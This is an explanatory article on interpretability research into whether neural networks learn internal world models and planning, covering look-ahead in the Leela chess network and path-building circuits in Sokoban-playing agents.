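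In Sudoku, a transition would be easy to compute in the network's own encoding, since placing a digit marks it as present in one row, one column and one box. When the researchers made those three changes in the patching experiment, the network responded as though the digit were in place. Because the researchers supplied the changes, the experiment shows that the network uses the state, but not that it predicts the next one.

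The distinction between states and transitions also applies to the two papers by Vafa and colleagues. The 2025 paper tests only states. The 2024 measures mix states with transitions, because a network can get a continuation wrong either by starting from the wrong intersection or by mispredicting where a street leads. Zhang's theorem is about state variables, and Richens's is about transitions, though it does not locate them in the network.

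The best evidence for an internal transition model that nobody built in comes from TaxiGPT. Learned simulators such as IRIS, by contrast, include a component designed to predict what comes next. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test, linear probes trained on some intersections predicted the next one correctly for 89.2% of legal turns at others. Both tests cover only a single turn. The network chooses its turns with a compass, and these experiments don't show it following the streets several turns ahead to compare routes.

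## Does a chess network look ahead without a search program?

A chess player often has to look past the next move. Giving up a knight, for example, looks like a blunder until one notices that capturing it allows checkmate. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, normally finds such moves by combining a neural network with a search program. Several groups have removed the search program and studied the network alone, which receives one position and chooses a move in a single pass. The network still plays well without search. A bot that used a slightly smaller version of it, also without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

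### What Leela learned from

The network that most of these researchers studied is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats the tokens of a text, so every square has its own list of activations at every layer. Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, 24 heads carry information between squares, and in the feed-forward step the network processes each square by itself. At the end, it scores a move from square i to square j as

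score(i → j) = u_i · v_j

where u_i and v_j are vectors computed from the final activations of those two squares. Anything that bears on a move therefore has to reach the move's start or target square by the last layer. A second output, the value head, uses the same 15 layers to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

Leela's designers supplied some of the rules of chess. The input for each square lists the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, and ordinary code removes illegal moves from the output. The network didn't have to discover how the pieces move across an empty board.

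It also had a teacher. Leela's training games come from the whole engine playing against itself, with a search program choosing the moves. This program, a Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations. At each position s in the tree, it follows the move a with the largest

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P is the probability that the network gives the move, N counts the search's visits to a move so far, Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through the move, and c sets how much the search explores. The rules of chess supply each new position and the value head scores it. When the search ends, the share of visits that each first move received becomes the network's training target:

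π(a) = N(s, a) / Σ_b N(s, b)

loss = −Σ_a π(a) log P(s, a)

Leela's network is trained to predict the result of a search in one pass. Jenner and colleagues note that the version they studied learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

Leela's network was trained on the output of a teacher that had a perfect transition model, an evaluator and a search routine, and it may have learned a compressed imitation of what they jointly produced. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore poor evidence that reward alone would produce it. The Sokoban agents are a better test of that because they had no search program to copy. But Leela's network never received the search tree, only the visit shares for the first move. Training still had to produce some internal way of computing those shares, and the result could have been heuristics rather than look-ahead.

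### The square where the third move will land

Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles to test for look-ahead. They count each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves. In one example, White moves a knight to g6 with check, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move, and filtered them using Leela and a much smaller chess network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was more or less forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

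For each puzzle they made a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept an alteration that ruined the winning move in Leela's output but hardly affected the small network, since a difference that only the stronger network registers is more likely to involve look-ahead. Then they patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the winning move in log odds, which for a probability p are

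ln(p / (1 − p))

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the first move's target square mattered most because the network reads its final scores partly from that square. In the layers between, the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In the example, the network's choice of the knight move depends heavily on information stored at h4, a square the rook has not yet reached.

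That information has to get from h4 to g6, and one attention head, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), carries some of it. An attention head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights connected the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a far larger effect than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together. In most puzzles the log odds fell by less, so the information must also travel by other routes.

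Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could pass on which squares it would then attack. To test this, the researchers blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through the moving piece's heads, except to the square the piece came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square, had little effect.

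Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's target. It receives the first move's target square, t, and gives every square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, U and V are matrices that the probe learns, and c is a learned constant. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. That comparison shows that the probe isn't doing all the work, but it doesn't exclude every alternative. A trained network might mark squares from which the enemy king is vulnerable, and the third move would often land on one of them even if the network never worked out a sequence. The results from the piece-movement heads are harder to explain in this way, because the damage depended on which piece would be making the third move.

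The choice of puzzles limits these results. They show look-ahead in some positions, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. The 92% applies to forced lines that Leela gets right, and in a quiet position there may be no single third move to predict. The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% of the original collection. In the remaining puzzles the effects were weaker, and L12H12's special weight mattered less than its other weights combined. The small network's failure also doesn't prove that a puzzle requires look-ahead, since a network about 280 times larger could have learned more patterns. However, the filters used only the two networks' outputs, and the researchers didn't tune the filters to improve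 the interpretability results, so the selection didn't guarantee that future squares would matter.

### Longer lines and rival lines

This would be closer to planning if the network followed longer lines and considered more than one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for both in the same network. Cruz first sorted the puzzles by the squares where the moves end. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves end on the same square and the third on another, while in a "123" puzzle all three end on different squares.

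The look-ahead depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Attention head L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles, but in another 123 no head stood out. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines without checkmate. A conventional engine's search routine would treat all these lines alike.

Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Seven moves, four by the solver and three by the opponent, seems close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

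Cruz also found that some of the network's look-ahead mechanisms work at more than one depth. In a line with target squares A, A, C, the solver moves to A, the opponent captures there and the solver then moves to C. Patching C had a strong effect when moves one to three or three to five followed this pattern. The effect was weak for the pattern A, C, C, in which the solver's second move recaptures on the opponent's square. L12H12 behaved in much the same way and could carry information directly from the fifth move's target square to the first move's. This suggests that the network doesn't have a separate set of rules for each depth. But some types of puzzle didn't fit these results, and a conventional search routine wouldn't depend on such patterns.

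When the opponent's reply ended on a different square from the other moves, patching that square had no strong effect in either study, although Cruz's probes could read the reply accurately. This may be a limitation of the measurement. Jenner and colleagues point out that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the solver's first move look worse, so patching would not be expected to lower that move's log odds.

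To study alternative lines of play, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and in which each was followed by a fairly predictable reply and third move. Only 609 met all his conditions. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. Attention head L12H12 carried information within each line but not between them.

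This resembles search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. But Leela's probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one move makes the other more likely. Two unrelated heuristics, each supporting its own move, would produce the same effect. The evidence doesn't show that the support for each line reflects how good its predicted outcome is. Cruz acknowledges that his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

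### Pathways for candidate moves

These studies began with the squares and attention heads where researchers expected to find look-ahead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to trace the whole computation of BT4, a larger Leela network. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

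Individual neurons in such a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many computations. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for every attention and feed-forward step. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which at most 30 are active on any square, and many have a clear meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variance in the outputs of the steps they replace, but in some layers they miss a good deal.

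For each candidate move, the researchers removed features one at a time, recorded how the move's probability changed and kept the most influential features. These features and the effects they have on one another make up the move's "reasoning pathway". Three metrics then compare the pathways of the network's top two moves. The first, path overlap, is the proportion of features that the two pathways share. If V₁ and V₂ are the sets of the 100 most influential features for each move,

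overlap = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

| Positions | Path overlap | Approximate number of shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 of 100 |
| Network confident in its first choice | 1.63% | 3 of 100 |
| Network torn between two moves | 8.39% | 15 of 100 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 of 100 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 of 100 |

The other two metrics measure how much removing one feature changes a later one. Path cohesion is the average relative change when both features are in the same pathway, and path coupling is the average when they are in different pathways. In positions where the network was confident, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network works out its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately.

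These two figures probably overstate the contrast. "Confident" means the first choice leads the second by at least 80 percentage points, so the second has a probability of at most 10%. In their case studies, Lin and colleagues mainly examine moves with a probability above 25%, because less likely moves give noisier pathways. This noise could make the pathways look more separate than they are. The architecture also makes separation more likely because it scores each move from that move's own two squares. Lin and colleagues found that influential features concentrate on those squares in the deeper layers.

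The separate pathways correspond to different candidate moves. A single pathway contains features for where the pieces stand, what they attack and what may follow, so the pathways aren't divided into a world model and a planner.

In one position that illustrates the mixture, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, where a bishop on d3 protects it. Features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all encode that the bishop covers h7. When the researchers cut the link from d3 in all three, the probability of the queen move fell only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Pushing the activations much harder against any one of these features lowered it to 0.7%. BT4 therefore seems to store several copies of this fact, much as Othello-GPT has many copies of the capture rule.

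In the same position, Black's rook doesn't defend h7. The researchers switched on the feature that marks a square as defended by an enemy rook at h7, and the queen move's probability fell to 9.3%, as it should if the square were defended. This clearly passes the test of use, but the feature describes the present board. The study's evidence of look-ahead comes from another position, with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 as in the earlier example. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, and a feature in the last layer carried the information back to g6. This is a single case, but it agrees with the earlier findings in a different network.

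BT4 ranked a pawn capture first, with a probability of 35.8%, even though the queen move was checkmate. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. They traced the error to features concerned with defence, which the network had apparently weighted too heavily.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

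Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar errors in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They extended the logit lens, which reads what a network would output if it stopped early. To get a complete set of move probabilities from a given layer, they switched off all later attention and feed-forward steps, kept the operations that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the usual output stage. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

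In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the full network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the filters from the earlier study, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They checked that, after the correct first move and reply, Leela gave the solution's next move a probability above 50% at each turn. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ended in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

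Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to test whether look-ahead had failed and the middle layers had found the right move by luck. Look-ahead was clearly still at work, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The third move's target square again mattered far more than other squares in the middle layers. Zeroing L12H12's special weight again cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

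It is less clear that look-ahead produced each of the lost solutions. The researchers tested the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Zeroing L12H12's special weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these. In the rest, the information may have travelled by other routes, or heuristics alone may have supported the move.

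The network usually drops the correct move very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have displaced it. That step processes each square separately, without new information from the rest of the board, so in these puzzles the network is reweighing information it already has rather than computing a new refutation at the last moment.

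Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured it with the hand-written formulas that an older version of the engine Stockfish used to score things like king safety and threats. For a concept c and a layer's move probabilities π, the layer's preference is

Δc = Σ_m π(m) × [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where s is the present position and s_m is the position after move m. If Δc is positive for king safety, the moves that the layer favours tend to make the player's own king safer. Early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the enemy king. Late layers shifted towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

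The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to compute the direction in activation space that most strengthens such a preference, and pushed the activations the opposite way. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer worked best, recovering 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

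This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. But the 71.7% may overstate how often it is the cause, because the same push also led the network to solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no finished solution to uncover. Most of the forgotten puzzles call for a sacrifice, a check or a capture, so a general push towards attacking moves would produce some of the answers whether or not the network had already found them by looking ahead.

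Since Leela learned by imitating a search, it might have learned to reject these moves from that search. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of cases. The training target would therefore have been right, but positions like these probably never came up in training. Sacrifices usually lose in ordinary games, so a rule against them works well there, but it carries over to the rare positions where it is wrong. When Leela plays with its search program switched on, it can recover the winning move, but it has to search more than it would if it started from the second-to-last layer's probabilities.

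The forgotten puzzles show close to the pattern of damage expected if the world model and planner were separate parts. As in the maze agent with a damaged planner, the network chooses the wrong first move, but a probe can still read its forecast of the third move. However, the last layer can't affect what a probe reads at layer 12, so the forecast would have been readable even if the parts weren't separate. The steering experiment avoids part of this problem by changing the choice directly, but Sandmann and colleagues didn't report whether steering also changed the representation of future moves.

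The last layer overrides the correct solution to some puzzles, but it can't simply be removed because it also accounts for about 600 points of the network's rating. The preference for safety is separable in the limited sense that it can be adjusted by shifting activations along a direction, but the layer that applies it is also important for choosing good moves in ordinary positions. This complicates retargeting a search. Someone could identify the look-ahead correctly, give it the right goal and still get a different move, because later layers combine its output with other factors.

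### Is there a transition model or an evaluator inside?

Nobody has shown that Leela's network computes a whole future board, as a chess engine's transition model does. Researchers had earlier looked for such a board in a chess network of the AlphaZero type, the design on which Leela is based, and didn't find one. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the present position from the network's first layer, then applied it to later layers, hoping to see the positions the network was considering. The same idea had worked on a small network that learned the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. On the chess network, the decoder mostly returned the present position with a few pieces added or missing, apparently at random, though it occasionally showed a legal queen move. The network may not have been searching, or it may have stored future positions in a format that the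 decoder couldn't read.

The later findings make the second explanation more plausible, although the network may store future moves without storing future boards. To find the rook mate on h4 in the example, it only has to take into account that Black's pawn will have moved from h7 to g6, without recomputing all 64 squares. The piece-movement heads could then supply the squares that the rook would attack. This would be a partial, local transition model, computed only where a line of play requires it. Or the network could have learned a pattern for one kind of sacrifice, with no general rule for how a capture changes the board. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, because they test which future squares matter, not whether the network correctly predicts the other consequences of a move.

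Even on the more generous reading, the transition model is not a distinct part of the network. The piece-movement heads are spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers, and Jenner and colleagues expect that they also do simpler jobs unrelated to look-ahead. A network also needs to know what a rook attacks to judge the current position. Blocking the flow of information through these heads for one future square selectively damages look-ahead, but it leaves the heads themselves in place.

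Leela has a recognisable evaluator, the value head, because its designers built one. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. A simple program that compared the value head's estimates for those two positions would almost always pick the correct move. The network's move probabilities come from the same 15 layers, yet they favour the wrong move. A similar gap between judging and choosing can appear in language-model agents.

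This result is evidence against the idea that the network predicts the position after each move and passes it to its own evaluator. If it did so reliably, the two outputs would agree far more often in these puzzles. Lin and colleagues found features in BT4's last layer that are active across the whole board when the position is very good or very bad, but these features describe the input position. No study has found a component that scores the position at the end of a predicted line of moves.

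The value head also passes a version of the reuse test, since the search program can apply it to any position and build a much stronger player from its evaluations. But the designers gave the head its separate output and training target, and the search program supplies the transition model. The head is only a small final stage, so using it requires running all 15 shared layers, including those that look ahead and those that choose the move.

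## What are the parts of the planner that a Sokoban network learns?

Unlike Leela's network, agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban learned from rewards alone. Researchers have traced one agent's planning to individual weights.

### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there. A single push can make a level unsolvable, sometimes long before this becomes apparent.

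In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced an agent called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. A layer updates every square by applying the same small table of weights, called a kernel, to the three-by-three patch around it. An extra connection gives each layer a summary of its own activations across the whole board.

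The layers are recurrent, which means that their activations carry over from one moment to the next. Every layer computes four numbers, i, j, f and o, for each channel and square, and uses them to update a memory c and an output h:

c_new = f × c_old + i × j

h = o × tanh(c_new)

The tanh function maps its input to between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. Before every move, the three layers run three times, with the last layer's output feeding back into the first. Researchers call each pass through the layers a tick. A small final network then turns the activations into a move and an estimate of future reward.

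The agent gets a reward for each box it puts on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. No part of it is designed to predict the next board or search through moves. After 250 million steps of training, the DRC that Bush and colleagues studied solved 97.3% of new levels.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues argued from the DRC's behaviour that it plans. It rivalled agents with a built-in model and search, such as MuZero, and it solved more levels when given extra time. Experimenters provide this time by repeatedly showing the agent the opening position and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues reported that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the gain shrank slightly with more than 16. Levels with long solutions benefited most.

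The agent also gets extra time to plan by taking steps that don't move any boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it often walks in circles before pushing a box, and that its internal plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained an agent with a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking, it replaced some of the circling with waiting, but the total number of circling and waiting steps stayed the same.

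Bush and colleagues used a set of hand-made levels to test more directly what the extra thinking time is for. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. It needed two thinking steps to solve that many when the corridor was ten squares long, and three when it was 14. This is what one would expect if part of the network had to work backward from the far end of the corridor, one stretch at a time.

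These results are consistent with planning but don't establish it, because extra ticks could also help a set of heuristics converge on an answer. The benefit of thinking time also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine in each level, so if the DRC searches, it doesn't search like A*.

### A plan laid out on the board

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself, which they guessed the network would store square by square. They defined two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the agent will not make that move.

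Their linear probes predict these variables from the 32 activations at a single square. In the middle layer, the probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 91 to 93 out of 100 for each of the four directions. A probe on the raw board gets very little information from one square, so it is fairer to compare probes that use a three-by-three patch. These scored 93 or 94 on the network's activations and 40 to 42 on the raw board.

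The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming moves in order. Probes for such a list had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan is more like a set of directions, each attached to a square of the board.

When Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, the arrows became steadily more accurate over the 15 ticks. In pictures of single levels, several lines of arrows grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the arrows first lead a box through a short corridor, a route that would cut the agent off from another box, and a few ticks later they take a longer way round. If the experimenters add a wall on the planned route, a new route appears. If they remove a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes switches to it and sometimes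 keeps the old route. These are selected examples, but they are the study's main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

Edits to the activations provide firmer evidence that the plan affects behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route and an arrow to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random probes scaled to a similar size.

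| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, which suggests that almost any disturbance can push the agent off the short route in some of these levels. The trained probes still did much better in every layer. Edits could also improve play. In another set of corridor levels, which the agent never solved without thinking steps, adding an arrow for the agent at the mouth of the corridor could be enough to make it push the box out of the way and finish the level.

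Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's route succeeded more often than those Taufeeque and colleagues made with their own probe of the agent's movements, which worked 7.1% of the time. This may be because Bush and colleagues edited a whole route in levels built to have two, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time in difficult levels that might offer no good alternative. For box movements, the single-square edits worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success means that at least one of the three other directions worked. Both studies therefore support the view that the agent uses a plan, which seems to consist mainly of routes for boxes.

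Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies that benefited from thinking time were also those from which probes could read the plan well. The correlation is strong, but it is weaker evidence than the edits because many things improve together early in training.

### Other networks and another game

The DRC's grid of activations matches the board square for square, which makes it easy to store a plan made of arrows. Bush and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on a ResNet with 24 blocks of convolutional layers and no recurrence. Probes found the same two variables, and edits again changed the agent's route. Probes for box pushes improved until about block 10, and probes for the agent's own movements until about block 16, as if the network computed the boxes' routes before the agent's. A plan of this kind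 doesn't require recurrence, but the ResNet is also convolutional and keeps the layout of the board.

The results were much weaker in Mini PacMan, a game in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. A DRC trained on this game showed little sign of the arrows found in Sokoban. Probes could read which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but Bush and colleagues were unsure whether the network also stores the directions in the same form. The agent often seemed to plan as far as a nearby prize, such as a pill or an edible ghost, and then replace much of the plan. These results, which Bush and colleagues call very preliminary, fit the idea that the form of the plan depends on the game as well as the network.

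### How the network builds a path

Probes can show that a plan is present, but not what produced it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the 96 channels of the network from the 2024 paper and the kernels that connect them.

The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. A path channel has a direction, such as "box moves right", and a strong activation at a square means a box will leave the square in that direction. Twenty channels do this for boxes, ten for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other channels, eight indicate the next move, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear meaning. The researchers checked the labels by editing the channels to make the agent take a different action. The edits worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels, slightly better than the best result for the earlier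 probes. They worked 53.2% of the time for the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term channels, for roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, for steps up to about 50 ahead. If one box will move right off a square and another will later move down off it, a long-term channel stores the "down" arrow. The short-term "right" channel blocks the arrow's transfer to a short-term channel until the first push is over.

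A path begins in the encoder, which processes the picture of the board. The encoder's kernels activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. One kernel copies an activation in the "right" channel to the next square on the right, another copies it to the square on the left, and similar kernels do the same for the other directions. A fragment can therefore grow forward from a box or backward from a target. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. These kernels are weaker, so a path usually turns only where it can't continue straight.

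The encoder and the channels that mark targets and boxes add negative values at walls, at targets and beside boxes. These values cancel the activation that spreads onto those squares. Without them, paths would run through walls.

The same negative values also remove dead-end paths. At a wall, o can become strongly negative, which makes h = o × tanh(c) negative, and the extension kernels carry this negative value back along the path. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a large level where a path growing back from the target took a wrong turn and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back to the junction, weakened the wrong branch and let the right one grow. When they forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network kept a path that ran through the wall.

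They then repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They say the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between directions.

The network makes that choice through a winner-takes-all mechanism. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions weaken each other, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. In a level with two equally good paths, the network soon dropped one of them. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active.

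The agent's channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. They also extend a separate path from the agent to the square behind the box. Four channels pick out the arrow at the agent's own square, and four more spread it across the whole grid so that the final network can use it. After the move, the new picture shows the agent or the box in its new place, and the encoder's kernels cancel the arrow the agent has just followed.

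### A worked example

In a small invented level, for example, the agent can reach the squares above and to the left of the box, so it can push the box down or right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | floor | wall |
| B | floor | wall | wall |
| C | floor | wall | wall |
| D | target | wall | wall |

Three pushes down solve the level. One push right puts the box in A2, where it is stuck for good.

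Suppose the encoder gives the box's square 1.0 in the "right" channel and 0.8 in the "down" channel, so the wrong move starts ahead. It also gives C1 0.8 in the "down" channel, because a push down from there puts a box on the target. At each tick, every square gets

new value = encoder's signal + ½ × value behind + ½ × value ahead

where "ahead" means the next square in the channel's direction. The target holds the "down" channel at zero, which ends the path there. Once a path reaches the wall at A3, the "right" channel has the value −2 at that square.

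| Tick | Right, A1 | Right, A2 | Right, A3 (wall) | Down, A1 | Down, B1 | Down, C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | −2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.81 | −0.38 | −2 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

At tick 1, the fragments from the box and the target meet at B1 and then strengthen each other. The path to the right hits the wall at tick 2. The resulting negative value reaches A2 at tick 3 and the box at tick 4, when "down" overtakes "right" by 1.40 to 0.81. Subtracting the other direction's value from each gives "down" +0.59 and "right" −0.59. The real network does this subtraction at every tick, and it also has turns, several layers and much messier numbers.

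The 1.40 at the box's square marks "down" as the planned push, and its size makes that plan win. The factor of ½ extends a path to the next square and also carries support or penalties along the path, so setting it to zero would stop both.

### What happens when the network forgets its plan

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network relies on its path channels by erasing the channels' memory. At every step, they replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have produced had it started from a blank state at the previous step. The channels could still process the latest pictures but kept nothing older.

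| Channels without long-term memory | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 shows that the greater number of path channels does not fully explain why they matter more. The network keeps its long-term plan mainly in the path channels.

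This separates the stored plan from the rest of the network, but it doesn't separate a planner from a world model. The path channels also hold the values of plans, as the worked example illustrates, and the knowledge of how boxes move is in the kernels, which the experiment didn't change. The 10.5% also doesn't show that the remaining channels are unimportant. A channel that marks targets can get them again from the next picture, so losing its memory has little effect. In the researchers' notes on individual channels, removing one that marks boxes and targets changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels.

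### Where the model, the plan and the value sit

| Role | Where the network carries it out | What else the same part does |
|---|---|---|
| Present board | The picture, the encoder and eight channels for targets, boxes and the agent | Starts and stops paths |
| Transition model | Plan-extension kernels, with negative signals at obstacles | Carries value along paths and favours short ones |
| Plan | 59 path channels, spread over three layers | The strength of the plan serves as its value |
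| Value of a plan | The strength of the same path channels | Marks which direction the plan takes |
| Choice between plans | Kernels between short-term channels for different directions | Keeps the arrows at each square consistent |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model because they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. The term fits that one rule, but a complete next board doesn't appear anywhere in the network. The network handles each box separately, and each layer has its own plan and its own values. They also count the deletion of completed arrows as evidence for an internal transition model. This evidence is weaker because the deletion happens after the network receives the new picture, so it doesn't require prediction.

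By themselves, the kernels encode that a pushed box lands on the next square and that walls stop it. They don't explain how the network rejects a route because the agent can't get behind the box, as it appeared to do in several of Bush and colleagues' examples. That ability may depend partly on the channels for the agent's own path or on the unlabeled channels.

The value function is harder to recognise. In a 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for one with a probe, didn't find it, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by comparing the values of several plans. The later paper finds the value in the activations that make up the plan. These activations behave partly as a value function should, because they fall when a path hits a wall and the network chooses the path with the stronger activations.

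The path channels are a poor measure of reward, though. In one experiment, the researchers loaded the network's memory with two unfinished paths for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, even though every extra step reduces the reward. When the long path was three squares short and the short one was two squares short, it chose the short one. The network normally prefers short paths because they connect first, and the path channels don't seem to represent length at all. They measure something closer to how well a path's parts connect than to how much reward the path will bring.

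The network also has a conventional value estimate, which its designers added for training. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but they didn't test this. If they are right, even the one value function with its own output depends on the stored plan.

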